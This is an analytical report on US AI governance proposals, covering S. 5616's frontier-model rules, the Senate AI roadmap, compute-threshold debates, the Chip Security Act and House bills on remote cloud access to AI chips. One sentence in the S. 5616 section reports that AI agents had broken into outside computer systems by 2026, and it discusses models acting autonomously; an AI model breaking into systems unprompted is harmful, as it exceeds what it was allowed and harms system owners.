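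The bill defines a covered data center as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations a second. Like the executive order, it does not specify the numerical precision. Reaching the threshold takes 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, about 50,000 at 8-bit, and about 25,000 at 8-bit using Nvidia's advertised speeds with sparsity. An owner of 60,000 H100s could therefore conclude in good faith either that the law applies or that it doesn't. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the highest speed, in which case the register would include clusters of about 25,000 H100s.

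BIS's performance score for chips avoids this problem because an H100 scores about 15,800 at either precision. The bill relies on that score indirectly when it defines AI chips by their export codes. It could also have used the score to measure data centers, by adding up the scores of the chips inside.

The sentence's second flaw is the word "including". The order required links of over 100 gigabits a second between the machines. The bill covers sets of machines with the necessary capacity, "including those connected" at that speed for training frontier models. This wording makes the fast network an example rather than a condition, so the bill might also cover a building full of chips used to answer customers' questions, with no fast links between them. On a stricter reading, the reference to training limits the whole definition, and the building wouldn't count.

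A developer could also avoid registration by splitting a cluster between two data centers. BIS had foreseen this in its Federal Register proposal three months earlier, which dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center, but the senators kept that requirement.

The owner of a qualifying data center would have to report its location and the owner's name. Unlike the order and BIS's proposed rule, the bill does not require owners to report total computing power or to file quarterly, though the Secretary could set reporting dates by regulation. The office would have a list of owners and addresses, but no information about how large each site was, who was renting it or what they were training. The list would help an inspector who already had a reason to visit, but it would not reveal that a training run had begun.

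### Customer checks for foreigners only

Within a year of enactment, the office would issue know-your-customer (KYC) standards for chip sellers and cloud infrastructure providers to apply to foreign persons. Sellers and providers would record each customer's name, internet address where relevant, beneficial owner and "the location from where the purchased product will be used". They would also have to identify and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

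Unlike the framework, the bill would not vet Americans. But it covers much smaller transactions, because the framework applied to large amounts of computing and the bill has no minimum size. The bill's definition of a cloud provider includes anyone who rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software, so an American web host would have to check a Canadian who rented one small server. The office might have written lighter standards for small transactions, but the bill does not require it to.

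The definition of "foreign" would also leave many important customers outside the rule. A company organized under American law is a United States person whoever owns it, and so is any person in the United States. A Chinese firm could therefore set up a Delaware subsidiary and rent through it. The seller would have to record the beneficial owner of a foreign customer, but not of the subsidiary, where ownership would matter far more. Sellers must already check every customer to some extent to find out which are foreign, so extending a basic version of the rule to all of them might not have cost much more.

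The bill's closest provision to chip tracking is a record of where the buyer said, at the time of sale, the product would be used. The bill doesn't provide for inspections like those CNAS had proposed or a registry of later sales, and it doesn't require chips to confirm their own location, a method IAPS had described seven months before. A smuggler could name a data center in Malaysia, take delivery there and send the chips on to China. The seller would have complied fully, and the office would have a record of the false address. That record could help in a prosecution, but only after someone discovered the chips were missing.

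The bill lets the office collect "such other information" as officials consider appropriate, in addition to the items it lists. An under secretary might have tried to use that clause to demand proof of location, but it would have been a weak basis for doing so. Hassan had told the 2023 hearing that all AI hardware should eventually run only "fundamentally safe" systems, but the bill she joined contains no on-chip mechanism.

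### Review without a waiting period

Developers would have to follow mandatory standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity, and report on how they applied them. Before releasing a model, they would also run a test that the office had designed and send in the results, which the office could assess with a standard scoring guide. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* calls this a "take-home test".

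The test measures how much a model increases risk above a baseline, which the bill defines as what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. If one company has already released a covered model that gives useful help with a pathogen, a second company therefore could not defend its own model by arguing that the help was already available. Help from a textbook or a smaller AI model would be part of the baseline.

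The bill was further than the framework from MIRI's position on autonomy. Under the bill, the office "may not require" evaluations for any risks except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber ones. The framework had left other risks out, but the bill would forbid officials to add them. A cyber evaluation might catch some abilities relevant to autonomy, since a model that can break into computers for a criminal can also do so unprompted. But the bill's baseline is what a person could achieve without the model, so the evaluation would not measure what the model might do by itself. The office's biennial studies of new risks could cover autonomy, but would lead only to a report. AI agents had broken into outside computer systems by September 2026, which makes the limit on evaluations look worse than it did when the senators wrote it.

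After testing, the developer notifies the office, which may start a review. The office has 90 days from accepting the notice. It can prohibit release if it finds that the developer hasn't sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. It has to explain a refusal, and the developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill does not appear to require a developer to wait for the office's review before releasing a model. The developer must test the model and notify the office, and it may not release a model the office has already prohibited, but no clause forbids release during a review. A developer could therefore give notice and release the model on the same day. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window, but in the bill the 90 days are a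 deadline for the office.

Regulations might have closed this gap. One clause lets the Secretary set timelines for the bill's main duties, which would probably allow a rule requiring notice 90 days before release. But the Secretary does not have to use the clause, and a company that wanted to release early would have good reason to challenge such a rule in court. A late prohibition could still cut off access to a model on the developer's own servers, but other people would already have copies of an open model.

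The office's power to prohibit also expires. The office can use it only after a notice and review, and must announce its decision within five days of finishing the review. If researchers discovered a simple trick that defeated a model's safeguards six months after its release, the bill would give the office no clear way to reopen the review.

The sponsors told the public that the bill had "a presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase and has no approval step, but the effect is similar because a developer may go ahead unless the office objects. The Center for AI Policy repeated the phrase in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) and thought the bill would greatly improve security with little or no harm to innovation. The claim about innovation is easier to believe than the claim about security, because the bill puts few obstacles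 between notice and release.

A person who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, but a developer would not face that penalty for releasing a model before the office reached a decision. Anyone who broke another rule, including a data-center owner who failed to register, would face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill as a starting point for the next Congress, with 15 days left in the current one.

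### Clause by clause

| Subject | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or meant for a listed field | The same threshold and similar fields; must also be accessible to users in the United States |
| Changes to the threshold | Regular review | Commerce recommends, Congress legislates |
| Large purchases or use of computing | Seller or cloud firm reports them | No report |
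| Customer checks | Customers for large amounts of computing, especially foreign ones | Foreign customers only, with no minimum size |
| Data centers | No separate register | Owner reports name and location |
| Before training | Developer gives notice | No notice |
| During development | Safeguards and cybersecurity; reports possible | Red-teaming and cybersecurity standards; reports mandatory |
| Before release | Evaluation and a tiered license | Evaluation and notice; the office may review |
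| Power over release | Refuse a license or limit its terms | Prohibit release after a review |
| Oversight body | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Penalties | None specified | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

The largest change is that under the bill, a developer could release its model if officials did nothing, so an overworked office would let models through. The framework required a license before release, so an overworked agency would have held up the industry. A company trying to raise money or beat a competitor would much prefer the bill. Someone who thinks one bad release could be catastrophic would prefer the license and accept the delays.

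The bill dropped the tiers along with the license. The office could prohibit a model's release or leave the developer alone, but the bill has no provision for approving a model for vetted customers while refusing open publication. Officials might have reached that result informally by telling a company what would satisfy them on a second review, but they would have had to threaten to prohibit release entirely.

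Moran said that the group had written the bill after hearing from the technology industry, the government and others. Industry pressure is a plausible reason for the lighter duties, but he did not say which changes came from whom. The bill was also tougher than the framework in some ways, making reports on safeguards mandatory and adding penalties and a register of data centers.

### A developer with a rented cluster

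Suppose a fictional American startup, Larkspur, rents a cluster of 101,000 H100s in one building in Ohio from an American cloud company. The cluster can perform 10^20 operations a second. Larkspur trains a general-purpose model for 35 days at 40% of full speed, using about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and plans to publish the parameters.

Under the framework, the chip seller would report its sale to the cloud company to the government, assuming the executive order's level counted as a large amount of hardware. The cloud company would vet Larkspur and report its use of the cluster. Larkspur would notify the government before training the model and would need a license to release it. If the evaluation found a serious risk, the license might restrict access to vetted customers.

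Under S. 5616, the cloud company would have registered the building's address and its own name. It would not have to check or report Larkspur, which is a United States person, and the chip seller would not have to report the sale. Larkspur would have to follow the red-teaming and security standards and report on them, but the bill sets no date for that report. The office might first learn of the model when Larkspur sent its test results and notice of release, and Larkspur could then publish the model immediately. If the office prohibited the model on day 60, Larkspur would have to stop distributing it, but everyone who had already downloaded it would still have a copy.

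The hardware reports mattered even when a model fell outside both texts. If Larkspur stopped training after 28 days, for example, it would have used about 9.7 × 10^25 operations, too few for either text to cover its model. The framework would still have required the cloud company to report the use of the cluster, and an official who saw 28 days on such a machine might have asked how Larkspur had counted its operations. Under the bill, the official would have received only the address in Ohio.

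Larkspur could also rent only 22,000 H100s and pass 10^26 operations in about 133 days. At 16-bit precision, that cluster would probably be too small for either hardware rule, so the cloud company might have nothing to report under the framework, though Larkspur would still have to give notice before training. Under the bill, the site would not be on the register, and the office could know about neither the machines nor the model for more than four months.

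If Larkspur were a Singapore company instead, the bill's customer checks would apply. The cloud company would record who owned Larkspur and where Larkspur intended to use the service from, and would report anything suspicious. Larkspur could avoid these checks by renting through a subsidiary in Delaware. And if it offered the finished model only to customers in Asia, it could argue that the bill didn't cover the model, even though all of the training took place in Ohio.

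## The Senate AI Working Group's roadmap and on-chip security

In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer (D-NY) formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Mike Rounds (R-SD), Martin Heinrich (D-NM) and Todd Young (R-IN). It was a larger effort than Romney's group, which was working on rules for frontier models, and covered AI policy as a whole. Schumer's group arranged briefings for senators over the summer and nine closed meetings with outside experts, called AI Insight Forums, in the autumn. On 15 May 2024, a month after Romney's framework, it published a 31-page roadmap, which contains one sentence on security mechanisms in chips.

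### The forums

More than 150 people took part in the forums. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the first, on 13 September 2023, along with union and civil rights leaders. The next six forums covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and copyright. The last two, both on 6 December, covered catastrophic risk and national security.

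Most of the people who might have argued for limits on training compute attended the forum on catastrophic risk. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were there, along with Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI and Malo Bourgon, who ran MIRI. Two investors, Andrew Ng of AI Fund and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, also attended.

Participants submitted statements of up to five pages beforehand. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) focused on why people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) stressed the speed of progress, noting that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) referred to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

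This disagreement affects how people judge a compute threshold, which singles out a training run for its size before anyone knows what the model can do. People who fear the next large model will see the threshold as a sensible precaution, while those who share Ng's view will see it as a burden with little benefit. MIRI took the first view the following spring, when it asked the Romney group for a threshold that a regulator could lower quickly.

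In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) looked for common ground, calling AI "the ultimate dual-use technology" with both immediate and long-term risks. According to the working group's later summary of the forum, participants differed substantially over catastrophic risk but agreed that more research was needed, including standard baselines for assessing risk.

*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, records that the senators heard some proposals to base regulation on the amount of computation or the number of parameters, and others to base it on how people use a system. It does not identify who made them. Its summaries of the nine forums mention neither chips nor training compute, even for the national security forum, where Gregory Allen of CSIS participated. Allen had recommended licensing and customer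 checks by cloud companies to Hassan's subcommittee in September. The summaries therefore do not show who suggested the sentence on chips.

### What the hardware sentence asked for

The roadmap covers on-chip security in its national security section, in a paragraph about the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and its authority over exports. The senators encouraged "the relevant committees" to ensure that BIS manages critical technologies proactively. They also encouraged them to investigate whether AI's capabilities call for new legal authorities and to examine the "feasibility of options to implement on-chip security mechanisms" for advanced AI chips.

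The roadmap's passage on on-chip security doesn't commit anyone to act. The senators named no committee and set no deadline, and they asked only whether new powers were needed and whether a mechanism was feasible. A committee could have met the request by getting a memo from its staff and deciding that chips weren't ready. On this point the roadmap is closer to Dewey Murdick's position, which he had given to Hassan's subcommittee, that research should come first than to the eventual mandate Hassan wanted.

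A rule on exported chips would have gone to the Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee, which is responsible for approving legislation on export controls (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). A rule on chips used inside the United States might have gone to the Commerce Committee, which later received Blumenthal and Hawley's S. 2938.

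It is not entirely clear whether the senators wanted to require security features only on exported chips or also on chips sold in the United States. The paragraph is about exports, but BIS could already attach conditions to export licenses, so it needed little new authority to require a security feature on exported chips. It would have needed a new law to require the same feature on domestic sales. The senators also cite the growing capabilities of AI as the reason for new authorities, which is a broader concern than smuggling. They may not have distinguished between export and domestic requirements.

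In the roadmap, the senators called for non-defense spending on AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year. They asked for money for BIS to improve its computer systems, data analysis and staffing, and for research on designing and manufacturing future AI chips. None of these requests explicitly included money to investigate on-chip security. By December 2024, however, the Senate Appropriations Committee had separately asked the Commerce Department for a report on the subject.

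The roadmap has even less on data centers. The senators encouraged the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, to include the energy use of data centers and supercomputing clusters in its voluntary surveys. Electricity use roughly indicates a cluster's size, but an owner who wanted to hide a training run could decline to answer.

*US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that Schumer said committees would turn the roadmap into legislation instead of waiting for one comprehensive bill. The reception was poor, as the headline of *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) indicates, though IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, commended the roadmap. IBM opposed licensing for AI developers, which the roadmap had not proposed.

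### Capabilities first, with proxies in the meantime

The senators noted the proposals based on computation but encouraged committees to consider instead a "risk regime that focuses on the capabilities of AI systems", protects companies' proprietary information and allows innovation to continue. They wanted the regime to be updated regularly as research on capabilities advanced, and a framework to specify when the government should require an evaluation before deployment.

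Under such a regime, a small model that gives good instructions for making a pathogen would receive more attention than a much larger model that sorts invoices. This is an advantage over the Romney framework, which would not have covered any biology model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Deciding which models to test is difficult. If the law covers models with a dangerous capability, someone has to test a model for that capability before knowing whether the law applies to it. Testing every model would be impractical, so a regulator needs a simpler way to choose. Altman had recognized this problem in his May 2023 testimony.

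In one sentence, the roadmap recommends that committees "explore proxy metrics that may be used in the interim" where tests cannot yet measure capabilities directly. It does not name a metric, but training compute is the obvious candidate. The roadmap is therefore compatible with a temporary compute threshold. It is harder to reconcile with S. 5616, the Romney group's bill, which would have kept a threshold of 10^26 operations until Congress passed another law.

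### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler's case for compute, as a crude first filter that a developer can calculate before training, fits this interim role well.

Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, made the opposing case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). She argued that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Newer, smaller models often outperform much larger old ones. Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra training compute, for example by giving it tools or more computing time before it answers. Hooker preferred thresholds that are updated as the field changes, and an index combining compute with other measures of risk.

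The two sides disagree mainly about how much error is acceptable in a first filter, and less about the facts. Covering a harmless model is a small burden if its developer only has to file a report, but a large one if the developer has to wait for a license. Heim and Koessler's defense is therefore strongest for reporting requirements. It does less to answer Hooker's worry about dangerous models below the threshold, because a regulator that relies on the filter may never look at them.

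In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much computing goes into large models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI starting from a smaller model and putting more of its effort into post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run. Epoch's finding is an estimate because OpenAI had not published the figures.

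The change in method also affects how regulators should count operations. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional startup from the previous section, trains one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, nearly all in the main run. It then trains a better one with 5 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to practice problems. The second total is 8 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 covers only the weaker model. If regulators counted only the main run, as Heim and Koessler prefer, the better model would be at half the threshold.

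That preference was reasonable when fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute as the main run. In this example, post-training takes 60% as much. BIS's September 2024 proposal, which counted fine-tuning as training, would have measured the second model more accurately, though the total would still have been too low to trigger a report.

GPT-5 is a weaker argument against compute thresholds in general than it may appear. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again, and one smaller successor doesn't show that size has stopped mattering. It does show that a company's largest model may not be its most capable. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help by covering both of Larkspur's models, but it would also bring in more developers.

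### Several thresholds instead of one

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, proposed that lower figure a month after the roadmap appeared. Its president, Max Tegmark, had taken part in the October forum on innovation, and *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) sets out the five policy recommendations he submitted. *Turning Vision into Action* (17 June 2024), the institute's reply to the roadmap, offered provisions that committees could put into bills.

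The institute agreed with the senators that regulation should depend on capabilities, but argued that training compute was the best objective predictor of a model's capabilities before testing. Because any single measure would miss some models and invite evasion, it suggested several, any one of which would be enough. As examples it gave:

- more than 10^25 operations in training;
- more than 100 billion parameters;
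- more than two trillion tokens of training data;
- a score above a set level on a test of capability or risk.

A model that exceeded any of these levels would need an independent audit and a license before distribution. The institute chose 10^25 operations to match the European Union's AI Act, and said this threshold would apply to fewer than ten existing systems.

That estimate covers only the compute threshold. The data threshold would have covered far more models. A model with one billion parameters is small enough to run on a laptop, and training it on two trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^22 operations, roughly 0.1% of the compute threshold. A thousand H100s at 40% of full speed could train it in under nine hours. With slightly more data, the model would have needed a license. The institute offered its numbers as examples, but they show that a rule with several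 alternative thresholds can be much stricter than its best-known threshold. Requiring a minimum amount of compute as well as the two trillion tokens would have avoided this result.

The institute also noted that there was no agreed way to count operations. It wanted the new AI Safety Institute at NIST to write a standard for compute accounting. Developers would report their own figures at first. Once it became practical, they would have to supply cryptographic proof of how much computation went into training a given model.

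### A mandate for secure chips

The Future of Life Institute went much further than the roadmap on hardware. Congress, it said, should require companies to use secure chips when developing AI systems above its thresholds. The chips would protect the user's data, provide proof of their location, and have "the ability to switch chips off in emergency circumstances". The institute proposed two ways to write this into law:

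1. A statute would prohibit anyone in the United States from training an advanced AI system on chips without these features.
2. BIS would have to refuse an export license for a high-end AI chip that lacked the features, or for a dual-use AI model trained on chips that lacked them.

Few proposals of the period combined the two purposes of on-chip mechanisms so openly. The first provision would have made the chip part of a domestic licensing system, and the second would have used it to combat smuggling. The institute argued that location checks and remote shutdown could make up for weak enforcement of export controls. It also thought they could make the controls more selective, since BIS could allow sales of chips to China for harmless uses if it could detect when buyers had gathered them into a training cluster.

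The institute said that current chips could already do this. Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Google's AI chips had hardware for holding secret keys and checking a machine's software, and the H100 could also shield parts of its memory from other programs. The institute concluded that chip companies could modify their designs without serious costs. It was already working with the company Mithril Security on a demonstration, which it had described to BIS in response to the agency's October 2023 request for ideas.

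This was too optimistic for a shutdown mechanism that a determined owner would try to defeat. CNAS had agreed in January that many of the parts existed, but thought leading firms would need at least 18 months to harden them. The optimism is more justified for chips held by a cooperative American developer, which has less reason to attack its own machines.

The domestic rule also had a timing problem, because one of the institute's triggers was a test score. A developer can know its planned compute, parameters and data before choosing its chips, but it learns the score only after training. If a model trained on ordinary chips scored unexpectedly high, the company would have broken the law unintentionally. Limiting the chip requirement to triggers developers can calculate in advance would have solved this.

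The institute also recommended that Congress give BIS research funding to develop and deploy on-chip mechanisms. This proposal was a modest addition to the roadmap's request for BIS funding and far easier to pass than a ban on training with ordinary chips.

### The Chip Security Act

On 15 May 2025, exactly a year after the roadmap, a bipartisan group in the House introduced H.R. 3447, the *Chip Security Act* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led it with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas as the sponsor of the Senate version, S. 1705. The sponsors wanted to stop buyers abroad from sending American AI chips on to China.

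Smuggling seemed a larger problem by then. Fist and Grunewald's best guess for 2023 had been no more than the low thousands of chips. Transformer cites a later Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, which would be about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips.

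The requirements are clearest in the two versions that Huizenga drafted as amendments to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department a year to require that, before export, every covered chip have a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification. The rule would also have applied to re-exports and transfers within a country.

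The draft's list of chip security mechanisms includes periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that it still controls all its chips, and "ping-based" checks, in which a trusted server times a chip's reply. The draft also lets Commerce approve other methods. An on-chip mechanism is one way to meet the bill's chip-tracking requirement, but a company could also comply by sending someone to count the chips.

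The choice of method strongly affects enforcement. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 10,000 chips and secretly sends 2,000 of them to China. With frequent ping checks, those chips would no longer reply fast enough to show that they were in Malaysia, and someone would have to explain why. An auditor who came once a year might not discover the loss until months later, or might miss it entirely if the company borrowed 2,000 similar machines for the day. The company couldn't certify its own stock, because the draft allowed that only for companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries.

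The draft was unfinished. It gave Commerce two years to assess possible improvements but required it to report the results to Congress within one year. A bracketed question followed a clause on keeping records: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

### How the text changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a release from the House committee on China, describes the substitute as still requiring location verification and reports from chipmakers.

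Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the version he offered to the next defense bill in June, is more cautious. Commerce would first study which mechanisms are feasible, what they would cost and how well they would detect smuggling. Its report would be due in 210 days, and a binding rule within a year. Two years earlier, the roadmap had asked unnamed committees to investigate feasibility, with no set schedule.

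| Subject | Huizenga's draft, August 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Study before the rule | None | Report to Congress within 210 days; proposed rule within 270 |
| Deadline for the requirement | One year | One year, to the extent consistent with the study's recommendations |
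| Reports to BIS | License holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Later improvements | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require them |
| Who supplies information for a record of chips | License holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips |
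| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |
| Chips inside the United States | Outside the export rule | Expressly excluded |

Most of these changes favor the chip companies. Showing that a chip has not gone to China is technically easier than showing where the chip is, and reveals less about the customer. Commerce could also decide not to require reports, so a mechanism might detect a missing chip without anyone having to tell BIS. Huizenga said in March, in a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback.

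Both versions would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, much like the registry CNAS proposed in 2023. The later version, from June, is tougher in that it would let Commerce demand information for that record from nearly everyone who handles the chips, so BIS could track a chip beyond its first buyer.

The June text also describes the chips more precisely than S. 5616 did. It covers data-center products in the AI chip categories and in related categories ending in ".z", a suffix BIS uses for items that also meet the performance thresholds for AI chips. It does not cover ordinary processors or most network switches.

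Neither version would direct Commerce to require a "kill switch", a geographic limit on a chip's use, or any other feature that might reduce what the chip can do. Nor would Commerce have to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. These clauses limit what the act tells Commerce to do but don't expressly forbid it to use other powers, though the act wouldn't help an official who wanted a shutdown mechanism. The sponsors took up the export half of the Future of Life Institute's proposal without the off-switch and left out the domestic half.

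Software-based checks are faster to introduce because they can work on chips already in production. An owner might still extract a chip's key, so Commerce would probably also need occasional inspections.

Both texts address the risk that tracking will drive buyers to foreign chips, as Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, had warned in 2023. The earlier draft would have let Commerce first extend American export rules to foreign-made chips, then waive the tracking requirement if foreign competitors still undermined it. The later one would allow a waiver only if the Secretary found that tracking unduly burdened American competitiveness and was inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had failed to address the volume of foreign chips. The Secretary would also have to give Congress the supporting figures.

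The direct cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee version would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031, assuming Congress appropriated the money. CNAS had expected its full registry and inspection program to cost about that much each year. The bill would probably cost less partly because it leaves companies to do most of the checking.

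### Objections and the defense bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. But Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

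Feasibility matters legally because the bill requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. If Commerce accepted the association's view of location checks, it could rely on audits. Infobae reports that CSET, the Georgetown research center, concluded in September 2026 that the ping method was the cheapest option, while MIT Technology Review considered it the hardest to evade. If both are right, there is little reason to prefer audits except where a chip can't connect to a server.

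Nvidia has since weakened the argument that tracking chips is not feasible. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes this as part of a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter export controls. But a company policy is easier to reverse than a statute, and this one covers only some of Nvidia's customers.

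By then, the bill had a route to enactment through the Senate's defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the defense bill already contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. Support grew that month amid scrutiny of Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under US criminal investigation for alleged chip smuggling. Megaspeed said it complied with export law and would cooperate.

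On 3 December, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the final defense package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her sources said the bills had changed little. She described the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips sent abroad, so companies would apparently be able to choose the method. In early December, negotiators had not yet released the final text. The defense bill still had to pass both chambers and go to the President, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

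Even if the act becomes law, it will only help officials find diverted chips, not stop them from running. Foster plans to propose a stricter measure in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting. CNAS published a design for such a chip in January 2024, four months before the working group asked in its roadmap whether on-chip security was feasible.

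## House proposals on cloud access, model exports and compute disclosure

The Chip Security Act would help officials find chips smuggled into China. But Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them over the internet. In 2023 and 2024, House members introduced two bills on such rentals, along with one on exporting AI models and one on what developers disclose about their models. None of the four bills set a compute threshold.

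| Bill | What it governed | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4683, July 2023 | Rental of AI chips to users in China or Macau | None; the type of chip was the trigger |
| H.R. 8152, April 2024 | Foreigners' remote use of export-controlled hardware and other items | None in the text; BIS could have added a threshold |
| H.R. 8315, May 2024 | Exports of AI models, and Americans' work on them | None in the definition; Commerce could have added a threshold |
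| H.R. 6881, December 2023 | Information about widely used models | A figure that developers might have had to disclose |

### Why renting a chip was not clearly an export

The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, all of which involve an item changing location or hands. When a cloud company in Virginia rents out an H100, the chip stays in the building and still belongs to the company. The customer sends in data and instructions and gets back a trained model. The model may cross the border, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) says that BIS also lacked clear legal authority over transfers of AI systems.

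The same problem arises with chips abroad. If a company lawfully exports H100s to a data center in Malaysia, a Chinese customer can log in and use them without the chips moving again.

BIS did have some power over services, because its rules have long restricted Americans' support for certain foreign weapons programs, even when they export nothing. A cloud provider could break those rules by serving a customer it knew was designing missiles. But a provider often can't tell what a customer will do with a general-purpose model, and training one is not in itself a weapons program.

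The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024) that the government could regulate exports of advanced chips but not foreigners' remote access to them. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, was more cautious, saying in a floor debate that export law did "not explicitly cover" remote access (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2024). On that reading, BIS could have claimed the power under existing law, but a cloud company could then have challenged the agency in court.

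### A ban on renting chips to China

Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced H.R. 4683 with three colleagues on 17 July 2023. The *Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), or CLOUD AI Act, cites reports that Chinese entities were renting the advanced chips they could no longer buy. The Congressional Research Service told Congress about this gap two months after the bill was introduced. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to prohibit Americans, American companies and their subsidiaries from supporting the remote use of AI chips by any entity located in China or Macau.

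The sponsors took the term "support" from the existing rule on weapons programs and applied it to rentals for any purpose, rather than trying to redefine "export". The ban would have covered chips in BIS categories 3A090 and 4A090, which S. 5616 also used.

A cloud provider could have followed this rule fairly easily, because it needed to know only the type of chip and the customer's location. It would not have had to count operations or predict what a model could do. But because the bill referred to an entity's location and not its ownership, a hospital in Shanghai could not have rented a single H100 for an hour to sharpen X-ray images, while a Chinese company's Singapore office might have rented thousands.

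In July 2023, the export categories the bill relied on did not cover Nvidia's A800, so an American provider could still have rented A800s to Chinese customers. BIS's October 2023 rule added the chip, which would have brought it under the bill's ban if the ban followed the updated list.

The more lasting weakness was that a Malaysian-owned cloud company with no American parent could have lawfully bought Nvidia chips and rented them to the same customers. American providers would have lost the business without China losing much computing power. William Dally's warning about driving customers to foreign suppliers applies here, even though the supplier would be using American chips.

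There is also a case for allowing some rentals. A provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut the customer off the day it finds a problem, but it can't take back a chip that the customer has bought. A total ban on rentals gives up both advantages, though they are worth little if the provider doesn't monitor use.

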